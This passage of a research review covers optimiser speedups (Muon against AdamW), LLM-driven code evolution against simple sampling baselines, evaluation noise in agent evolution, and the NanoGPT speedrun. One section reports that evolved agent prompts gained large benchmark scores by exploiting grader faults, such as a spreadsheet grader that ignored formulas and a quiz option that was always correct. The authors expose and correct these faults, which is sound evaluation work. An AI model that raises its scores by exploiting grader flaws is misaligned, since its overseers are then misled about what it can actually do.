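*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. With external tuning, eight of ten entries beat the baseline. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based method related to SOAP, came first with a speed-up score of 27.87%. If the score is read as a saving in training time, Distributed Shampoo was about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline, which matches the highest speedup Wen and colleagues measured. Schedule-Free AdamW, which doesn't need a schedule for lowering the learning rate, scored 26.60%.

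Without external tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by 7.76%, and the other four entries were far slower. Much of an optimiser's value therefore depends on someone tuning it. The ranking does not hold for every task, since Schedule-Free AdamW scaled poorly in the language-model tests by Semenov and colleagues. The benchmark has since added a language-modelling task, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) evaluates 13 new self-tuning entries on the updated version.

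### Whether Muon's lead shrinks

Qiu and colleagues dispute that the lead of matrix-based optimisers shrinks with model size. They trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter and found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for wider ones.

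For Muon's main matrices, the paper's scaling rule keeps the learning rate η constant as the network gets wider, but reduces ηλ, the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, in proportion to 1/width. When Muon's learning rate and weight decay were instead scaled by a rule that suits AdamW, its lead over AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times. The paper also tested its own rule by doubling and halving the settings on the larger models, and no optimiser improved.

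This suggests a weakness in the study by Wen and colleagues. Its second phase retuned AdamW's weight decay with scale, but for Muon it retuned only the learning rate. The largest model was three times as wide as the smallest, so by the rule of Qiu and colleagues, Muon's shrinkage per step should have fallen to a third. If Muon's best learning rate hardly changed, a fixed weight decay (λ) would have left the shrinkage too strong. Nobody has rerun the 1.2-billion-parameter comparison with this setting corrected, so it is unclear how much of Muon's lost lead the correction would restore. The studies also differ in batch size and amount of data.

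Developers have adopted Muon for very large models. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, using a variant of Muon, and Microsoft AI used Muon for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2. Muon evidently works at that size, but companies rarely train a second such model with AdamW for comparison.

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA did make such a comparison on two fairly large models. Both were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion, 8 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion. Training each model took roughly 40 times as much computation as the largest runs by Wen and colleagues. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on both.

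The benchmark scores were less consistent. With equal batches, the smaller model averaged 82.5% in mathematics with Muon and 79.7% with AdamW, and its coding scores were the same with both. On the larger model, Muon's batches were twice as large as AdamW's. Muon scored higher in coding, with 63.5% against AdamW's 59.0%, but lower in mathematics, with 80.8% against 84.0%. Khona and colleagues matched the typical size of Muon's steps to AdamW's instead of sweeping the learning rate for each, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. The result is evidence against the forecast that Muon's advantage disappears by 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the speedup.

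Muon had a clearer advantage with very large batches, of 50 million tokens or more, where AdamW became unstable or used data less efficiently. Large batches let a developer spread a training run over more processors, so Muon could shorten training even if it saved little computation.

### The cost of Muon's extra computation

An optimiser that needs fewer tokens than AdamW may still not save training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on the language models when compared by training time. With the standard Muon code, the optimiser's own calculations took over half the training time. Poor tuning also hurt Muon more. A randomly chosen setting fell 13.7% short of the best on the paper's validation measure, compared with 7.5% for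 AdamW.

*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for diffusion models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its lead per step at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time. Better code reduces Muon's extra time per step, and Wen and colleagues cite work that puts it below 10%. Even at 10%, a speedup of 1.4 in tokens becomes about 1.27 in time, and a speedup of 1.1 disappears.

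An optimiser that reaches a lower loss in pretraining may also lose that advantage after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models pretrained with each optimiser. The AdamW models performed better once there was enough pretraining data, and larger models needed fewer tokens per parameter for this to happen.

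Variants of Muon now show the same pattern as AdamW's rivals. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared ordinary Muon with a variant that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls, using very small models and a single graphics processor. The variant was 1.52 times as fast with shared settings, but 1.03 times as fast after each was tuned separately. The remaining gain appeared with all four random seeds, so it is probably real. It seemed to grow with model size, but the larger sizes had only one seed each, and some of the best settings lay outside the range tried.

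With equal tuning, Muon and SOAP give a speedup over AdamW of about 1.3 to 1.4 times for models below half a billion parameters, and between 1.1 and 1.4 times at around a billion, depending on which method of scaling the settings is right. This saves 9 to 29% of the training tokens, before counting the optimiser's own computation. Nobody has published a speedup over a separately tuned AdamW for the largest models, where a 10% saving would be worth the most.

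## Search driven by language models against simple sampling

People designed AdamW, Muon and their variants, but researchers now also use automatic searches in which language models propose new programs. Li and Talwalkar's test, which compares a search method with random search on the same budget, works for these searches too.

Most of these searches use a loop called code evolution. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe its two components in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The generator is a language model that reads some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions of them. The evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs each new program and scores it. Programs with high scores join the population from which the generator takes its next examples. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced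 in 2025.

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The language model writes a program that outputs two coordinates and a radius for each circle, 78 numbers in all. The evaluator checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii. The best known sum was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586.

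AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but several groups have built similar systems. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes one from Sakana AI and applies it to circle packing, competition mathematics, programming contests and the training of language models. Such systems can have thousands of lines of code. They mix cheap and expensive language models, keep separate subpopulations of programs, and have rules for choosing which programs to alter next. Their developers often published good results without testing whether each part helped.

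### Sampling without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler procedures. One of them, independent sampling, sends the same prompt to a language model about 2,000 times, runs all the resulting programs and keeps the best. This is random search in which the language model supplies the random draws.

Conditioned sampling starts by generating 20 independent programs. It then picks three at random from those that ran without errors, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and generates 20 more. After ten rounds it starts over, and six trials produce 1,200 programs. It ignores scores when picking examples and selects by score only at the end.

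Gideoni and colleagues tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. In most of them, the goal is to find a better bound on a mathematical constant or a better arrangement of points, circles or spheres. Each method had a budget of $20 for calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models, enough for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. All methods used the same prompts, which contained very little mathematical advice. The arrows show whether a higher or lower result is better.

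| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.510 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
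| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances between points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied it on two. Conditioned sampling won four, tied two and lost three. That record is far too close to show that conditioned sampling is better than ShinkaEvolve, especially since ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, and ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery brought no clear advantage at this budget. The simple methods also took only one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for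 ShinkaEvolve, because many of their programs can run at the same time.

AlphaEvolve beat the earlier record on all nine problems, while ShinkaEvolve and conditioned sampling each did so on four. Nobody outside Google knows how much AlphaEvolve's runs cost, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably far more than $20. Some of the simple methods' wins also mean little. One was on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, a simple method won by 438 to 402, but both results were far below the 592 that mathematicians had already reached.

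ShinkaEvolve probably got a fair trial. It was not competitive with its default settings, so Gideoni and colleagues adjusted several of them, while they barely tuned the baselines. They capped how long the language models could reason about each program, both for ShinkaEvolve and for the baselines. Lange, who led ShinkaEvolve's development, helped with its runs, and Gideoni's co-author Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed it, so the team had little reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

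The experiment also shows how much a hint in the prompt can change a result. Independent sampling scored 2.632 on circle packing with the minimal prompt. After Gideoni and colleagues added to the prompt a function that finds the largest possible radii for given centres, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's score of 2.63598 in 1,000 samples. The original ShinkaEvolve paper compared its circle packing with published results from systems that had used different prompts, so some of the difference in scores may have come from the prompts.

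A hint can also make results worse. ShinkaEvolve's usual starting program places the circles in rings, and two of three runs from it ended with worse packings than all three runs from a nearly empty program. Adding ShinkaEvolve's original prompt, which describes typical good and bad solutions, fixed this.

### A better formulation of one problem

Every method in the table reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality. Either this is the best possible bound, or the search space they shared kept them all from finding a better one. Gideoni and colleagues determined which was true by changing the search space.

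The problem concerns an even function *f* and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the smallest distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. If neither *f* nor $\hat f$ is positive at zero, the two distances cannot both be very small, and

$$A(f)\,A(\hat f)\ge C$$

for some constant *C* whose exact value is unknown. Each suitable function gives an upper limit on *C*, so the search looks for a function that makes the product small.

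In 2017 Gonçalves and colleagues tried functions of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right)e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, and the numbers $\alpha_n$ must make $f(0)=0$. Every such function is its own Fourier transform, so the product is simply $A(f)^2$. They reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family, in which only three numbers are free, and reached 0.3521.

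Gideoni and colleagues extended the sum from *n* = 3 to *n* = 7, which allows many more functions. They also made the calculation more stable by rescaling the polynomials, so that the highest power in $H_{28}$ has a coefficient of 1 instead of the usual 2²⁸, or about 268 million. Numbers of that size cause rounding errors.

With the same $20 budget, independent sampling, conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had gained by searching the old one. A more elaborate search of the old family would probably have gained nothing, since four different methods had already reached the same value there. The searches for recurrent cells likewise could not find a better output layer, because it lay outside the family they searched.

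This is only one of the nine problems, and it is unusually favourable to the argument. It has just three free numbers, so almost any competent search will find the optimum, and the methods could hardly differ. A better search could matter much more on problems with thousands of free numbers.

The developers and users of AlphaEvolve agree that its results depend on how the problem is formulated. Georgiev and colleagues noted that a good formulation, or telling the system about a relevant theorem, could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it to valid solutions. Records set this way still count, but those experts deserve some of the credit.

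### Problems on which evolution does better

The second autocorrelation inequality is a harder test of search. The solution is a step function with any number of steps, and no score can exceed 1. ShinkaEvolve reached 0.8955, above the old record of 0.8892, while both simple methods stayed below that record. In the later study by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve reached 0.96102 with an irregular function of 50,000 steps. Simple sampling has not been shown to come close to that score, but nobody seems to have tried it with a comparable budget.

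*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) improved on code evolution by changing what the language model writes. Normally the model writes a complete program that outputs a solution. In ImprovEvolve, it writes one function to create a starting solution, one to improve a given solution, and one to perturb a solution at random. A fixed procedure alternates between perturbing and improving, and keeps the result only if it is at least as good as the solution before the perturbation. This lets the search escape solutions that small changes cannot improve.

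The ImprovEvolve paper compares its method with ordinary code evolution on packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. With equal settings and time limits, ordinary code evolution reached a side length of 3.9296, and ImprovEvolve reached 3.9245, a new record. On the second autocorrelation inequality, ordinary code evolution scored 0.9478 and ImprovEvolve scored 0.9512. After an expert adapted the evolved program to start from AlphaEvolve's solution, it raised the record from 0.96102 to 0.96258.

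These results show that code evolution can produce new mathematics. They also support Gideoni and colleagues, because the gain over ordinary evolution came from people designing a better task for the language model. Kravatskiy and colleagues report that the first few programs, written before any evolution, were already competitive. Testing independent sampling with the same three functions would show how much the evolution added after that.

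General-purpose solvers provide another kind of strong baseline for the hexagon problem. Berthold and colleagues wrote it as a standard optimisation problem and ran the solvers on it without evolving programs. The solvers reached 3.9249 (lower is better), clearly better than AlphaEvolve's 3.9301 and only slightly worse than ImprovEvolve's result.

Differences between evolution systems may also be real. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. But this comparison doesn't show whether any of them beats simple sampling.

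### Agent scaffolds and machine-learning competitions

A circle packing's score is exact, since the same 78 numbers always give the same sum, but an AI agent's score changes from one test to the next. In a second experiment, Gideoni and colleagues studied scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. Each scaffold could make up to ten calls per question to GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI. Independent sampling tried 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve tried about 60, and an older system called ADAS used up to 90 evaluations. The scores came from three attempts at each AIME'24 competition problem.

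When the chosen scaffolds were then tested on the 2025 competition, their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. A simple hand-written scaffold, which runs the model several times on the same question and returns the most common answer, lost only about 5 points, probably because the 2025 problems were harder. When Gideoni and colleagues re-tested the scaffolds with ten attempts per problem, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling 49% of the time. The hand-written scaffold, using the most common of ten answers, did better than either.

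Noise in the scores can explain the extra drop of at least 5 points. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of an accuracy score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts per problem. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts it is about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 2.2 standard deviations, or 5 points, above its true accuracy.

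Testing every scaffold with sixty attempts per problem would cost over 20 times as much as testing with three. Gideoni and colleagues suggest an evaluation cascade, which tests every scaffold briefly and then only the promising ones thoroughly. The cascade helped independent sampling choose a better scaffold, but that scaffold only matched the vote over ten answers.

Their third experiment used ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor to write a program that learns from the competition's data. The rival was AIDE, a code-evolution system made for such competitions. Conditioned sampling beat it in six of the ten, and each won medals in five. Independent sampling was weaker, with medals in three. (The paper says that it matched or beat AIDE in three competitions, but the printed scores show only two.)

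Programs for these competitions almost never run at the first attempt, so both simple methods needed an added step in which the language model reads the error messages and repairs its program. This feedback is clearly useful here, but AIDE's more elaborate memory of earlier programs gave it no clear further advantage.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, examined noisy scores on a much larger scale. They studied agent evolution, which leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and improves the material around it. This can be the prompt, a document of instructions called a skill, a memory of past tasks, or the harness, which is the code that runs the agent. As in code evolution, a language model proposes a change, the agent attempts some tasks, and the change stays if the score is good enough. They hypothesize that language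 models propose improvements, but that the evaluations have too little resolution to identify them.

They tested seven methods with six language models on four benchmarks, which cover household tasks in a text simulation, spreadsheets, questions about US Treasury documents, and work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench). They did 1,030 evolution runs in total, at least eight for each combination of method, model and benchmark they tried. They tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times, which let them separate the variation between runs from the variation between tests of the same agent.

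The first, σ, is the standard deviation of the score when the same agent takes the same test again. The second, τ, is the standard deviation in true quality between agents that come from separate runs of the same method. If each of two methods runs *N* times and each resulting agent takes the test once, the difference between their average scores has a variance of $2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/N$. The number of runs needed to detect a true difference Δ is therefore

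$$N\ge 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2).$$

Here α is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and 1 − β is the chance of detecting a real difference. The *z* terms convert these chances into numbers of standard deviations. For the usual choices of 5% and 80%, the terms are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.80.

To find a realistic Δ, Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution. The new method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation of a single run with a single test was typically about 4.1 points, so τ² + σ² is about 16.8, and

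$$N\ge\frac{2\times2.80^2\times16.8}{3.4^2}\approx22.8.$$

Each method therefore needs 23 runs to detect a 3.4-point lead. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, Δ, so detecting a 1.2-point lead would take 181 runs per method and a 6.6-point lead only six. On the other three benchmarks, detecting a 3.4-point lead takes 5, 10 and 19 runs per method.

None of the 171 published results included an estimate of its variation, and only six were averages over several evolution runs. If two methods are each run once on Terminal-Bench, one that is truly 3.4 points better would score higher only about 72% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. When Zeng and colleagues drew one run at random for each of four methods, the best method scored highest 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

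Testing each agent more often takes less compute than repeating the whole evolution, but it reduces only σ. On Terminal-Bench, σ is much larger than τ, so with many tests per agent, about three runs per method would be enough instead of 23. Where τ is large, as on the household tasks, more runs are harder to avoid.

### Better candidates and lucky ones

Zeng and colleagues next checked whether the language model proposed any skills worth keeping. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills after studying attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. On average the agent succeeded 49.2% of the time. Choosing the best skill separately for each task raised this to an estimated 61.8%. But choosing the best of 100 noisy scores would raise the measured success rate even if all the skills were equally good. Simulations of that case gave 58.4%,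 so the real improvement available was about 3.4 points.

This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that good candidates exist. Under a stricter assumption about how much the skills differ, the excess fell to 2.2 points and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The paper also cites one skill that scored 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above average. However, with 160 attempts per skill, the standard error can be as high as 4 points, so the best of 100 equally good skills could score about 10 points above the average by luck.

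The test of selection used another 100 skills and 11 tasks. A selector had to pick the better of two skills based on the result of one attempt with each, and the remaining attempts served to estimate the skills' true quality. It picked correctly 49.7% of the time. The selection rules of two published methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, used two attempts and were correct 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%.

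This test was harsh, because one or two passes or failures on a task contain very little information, and the selector had to guess when two skills had the same result. In practice, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA add up results over many tasks. Zeng and colleagues therefore also examined complete runs of both methods on Terminal-Bench, eight per method with each of two language models, and re-tested every version of the agent produced along the way. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during evolution, but in the re-test the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

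This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy scores probably overstates how good that candidate is. If an agent and three modified versions are equally good, the best of their four scores will on average be about one standard deviation above the true value. Terminal-Bench scores typically had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.0 points over 53 test tasks. Evolution used only 18 validation tasks, with one attempt at each, so the standard deviation there should be about 6 to 7 points. SkillOpt-Lite made three rounds of changes on this benchmark, so noise alone should produce an apparent gain of about 6 to 7 points, which is most of the gain the runs recorded.

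The curse also blocks later improvements, because once a mediocre version has had a lucky score, a truly better one has to beat that inflated score. When Zeng and colleagues gave SkillOpt-Lite 16 validation attempts per task instead of one, the average final test score over 16 runs rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The search could therefore find improvements that it had missed with the usual evaluation, but this took 16 times as much validation.

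Testing on questions that the search never used removes the bias from the reported score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to do this after the search has ended. Their procedure repeatedly splits these questions in two. It uses one part to set a weight for each remaining candidate and the other to measure how well the weighted choice does. In their experiments with 11 language models, reporting the winner's original score instead could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

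Another useful check is to measure how much an unchanged system's results vary between runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same untrained model 200 mathematics problems twice, and it appeared to have learned six and forgotten nine.

### Large gains from one sentence

Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points from agent evolution, much too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues found similar gains in their own runs. To find the source, they read the evolved prompts and skills, wrote the rule that seemed most responsible as one sentence, and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

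On the spreadsheet benchmark, the sentence was an instruction to write computed values into the cells and never formulas. The benchmark's grading program did not recalculate the spreadsheet, so it read every formula as an empty cell. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% at the start, 64.6% after evolution and 62.5% with the one sentence. When Zeng and colleagues recalculated the spreadsheets before grading, the original agent scored 58.0% and the evolved one 64.7%, so the gain from evolution fell from 31.1 points to 6.7.

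Other benchmarks had similar faults. A grader for AIME problems accepted only a bare whole number and rejected correct answers in any other format. On a benchmark of research mathematics, 85 questions included the option that one of the other answers is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option was correct in all 85, so an agent could answer them without doing any mathematics. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the faulty evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

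A gain can be genuine even when one sentence of instructions is enough to produce it. On a privacy benchmark, an instruction to remove personal details before sending a request to another system worked slightly better than full evolution with two of the three models. Zeng and colleagues found nothing wrong with the grading, so the agent did improve there, but a person could have written the instruction without any search.

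GEPA also kept a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, because its prompts made the agent find more of the relevant articles. On HoVer, a claim-checking benchmark, better search strategies produced gains of 8 to 13 points, and one sentence recovered less than half of the gain with two of the three models.

The largest genuine gains came from two methods that rewrite the harness. On the household tasks, they improved two of the three models tested by 16 to 32 points. The original agent could see only its last two steps, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. As with the LSTM, correcting a badly chosen setting in the baseline gave a large improvement. This time an automatic search found the correction, and the gain was large enough to distinguish from noise.

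Zeng and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to searches like AlphaEvolve's, where the evaluator gives an exact score. They tested selection only on Terminal-Bench, and the searches there were short. GEPA had at most 128 evaluations on Terminal-Bench and 1,210 on the household tasks. A longer search might have proposed larger improvements, which would be easier to detect.

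## Contests and agents that speed up a fixed training run

Some of the large gains that Zeng and colleagues traced came from a fault in the starting point. A public contest in which every entry must beat the current record soon removes such faults, because anyone who notices one can set a record by fixing it. The baseline is then always the best published recipe, and later records show how much improvement was left after many people had tuned the same program.

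### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented contest of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan, one of Muon's inventors, started in 2024. Contestants compete to train a small language model in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 processors, stopping when its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27. The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. His training run took 45 minutes on the same hardware.

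The rules in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's home page, let contestants change almost anything except the stream of text. Contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target of 3.28, so one lucky seed is not enough. Changes that only make the code run faster are exempt. But the rule does not compare a new entry's loss with the previous record's. If the previous record finished below 3.28, a contestant can therefore save a few steps by stopping at a slightly higher loss that still meets the target.

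METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. By then the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Wang (2026) reports that in June an automated research system from the company Recursive Superintelligence lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, bringing the total speedup to 35-fold. This slightly understates the progress, because Jordan tightened the timing rules after record 21, which added about four seconds.

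The average record up to March 2026 cut the training time by a little over 4%, but later gains were much smaller than early ones. The median cut was 7.6% among the 22 improvements up to May 2025, when the record was 2.98 minutes. The next 54 records cut 93 seconds in total, or about 1.4% each.

The gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. A 31-fold speedup is about five doublings, and the five largest of the early records contributed 2.3 of them. Each of those five cut the training time by 21% to 32%, and three of them combined several changes, so the gains from individual ideas were smaller still.

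The table sorts the first 22 improvements by their main change.

| Kind of change | Records | Combined speedup | Largest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 10 | 4.56 | Four changes at once, including a new activation function (1.47) |
| Settings | 4 | 1.66 | A better learning rate, together with a new way to encode word positions (1.43) |
| Systems engineering | 6 | 1.46 | Sharing Muon's extra computation among the processors (1.16) |
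| Optimiser | 2 | 1.41 | Muon (1.26) |

Some records fit more than one row. The hardest to place made training 1.43 times as fast by switching to FlexAttention, a new software tool that let the model handle much longer stretches of text at once. If it counts as systems engineering, architecture falls to 3.19 and systems engineering rises to 2.09. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used a language model to sort the records and also found that architecture contributed most.

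Most of the speedup came from using less computation. Karpathy's run used 10 billion tokens. When the record stood at three minutes, contestants needed 0.73 billion, so tokens had fallen 14-fold and time 15-fold. Gundlach estimates that doing the same computation faster sped up training only about 1.1 times over the whole contest. This is less than the 1.46 in the table, probably because part of the systems work only offset time that other changes had added, such as Muon's own calculations.

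### Catching up and inventing

The 45-minute starting point was a reproduction of a 2019 model, and nobody had tried to make it as fast as possible. The early records mostly caught up with what other laboratories already did. METR classified every record by where its idea came from. Techniques taken directly from a paper or library made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas that originated in the contest 1.6 times. Muon alone accounts for a factor of 1.26 in that 1.6.

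METR also judged how deep each idea was, with help from a language model. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times, so deeper changes contributed a further factor of about 1.5. One shallow change, lowering the cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, cut the training time by 5%.

Contestants invented more often as they ran out of ideas to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, but a third of the later ones did. These inventions included Paired Head Attention, a form of attention with no clear precedent. They were cleverer on average than the early records but gained far less, as one would expect if the easy improvements were made first.

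*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists changes from the later phase, in 2025. It roughly estimates that ten changes to the model or its training saved 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved 9. The median change saved 1.5 seconds and the largest saved 4. Most failed attempts go unreported because the log lists only successes. An exception is *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), which describes dozens of failed experiments with optimisers, activation functions and schedules before a new gate on the attention layers saved 0.6 seconds.

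### Transfer to larger models

The contest's second track tests whether tricks that speed up training of the 124-million-parameter model also work on a model with 350 million parameters. Karpathy's code took 5.8 hours to train the larger model. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the small model's recipe and cut this to 29.3 minutes, a speedup of 11.9 times. The small model's record that week was 15 times faster than its own starting point, so most of the gain carried over.

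Jordan had also scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, and cost $233. Karpathy's version had cost $576, 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the records at the time were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than the starting run. The two comparisons use different measures, so they show only roughly how much of the gain was lost on the larger model, but Gundlach also finds similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger on the small model.

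Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that many recent improvements to nanochat, his own training code, came from the speedrun. Muon has spread furthest, to models with about a trillion parameters, although its measured advantage over a tuned AdamW is only 1.1 to 1.4 times. Some of the other changes originally came from larger models. Rotary embeddings, which the second record adopted to encode word positions, were already standard, and the cap on output scores follows Google's Gemma 2. Jordan nevertheless expects that some changes, including that cap, will not scale, and the largest test of the combined recipe on the contest's home page used a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

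### Agents in the contest

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but most recent human records are too, so these four cases cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people. In the most interesting one, an agent called Station found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months.

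A larger trial used the contest's optimiser track, where contestants can change only the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate, and the entry with the fewest training steps wins. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 processor-hours. The agents reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

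The agents were good at sweeping settings and combining published methods. In one phase, Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved the baseline. About 20 of the steps saved came from removing components that the agents had added earlier and that were slowing the model's learning.

The agents often tried a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, a mistake also common in the optimiser papers, and so dropped promising methods too early. One example Prime Intellect gives from the first phase is SOAP, which later became part of both agents' best recipes.

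### Autoresearch and ordinary tuners

In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch*, which turns the same process into a simple loop. A language model edits a training script, the script trains a small model for five minutes, and the program keeps the edit if the small model predicts held-out text better. Otherwise it restores the old version. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that when he applied all 20 to a larger model, the time to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

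Each accepted change therefore saved about 0.6% on average, and about 97% of the attempts failed. Keeping every edit that improves a single score can admit some that improved it by chance, but the 20 changes together also improved a larger model, which is a separate check, so they probably did help. Karpathy had thought the script was already well tuned. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), the discoveries included two omissions in the existing recipe, a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and a lack of regularisation on a set of parameters.

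Karpathy did not compare the agent with an ordinary tuner, but Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) did in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 settings from the autoresearch script, including the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates, and gave each method 24 hours on one processor for each of three seeds.

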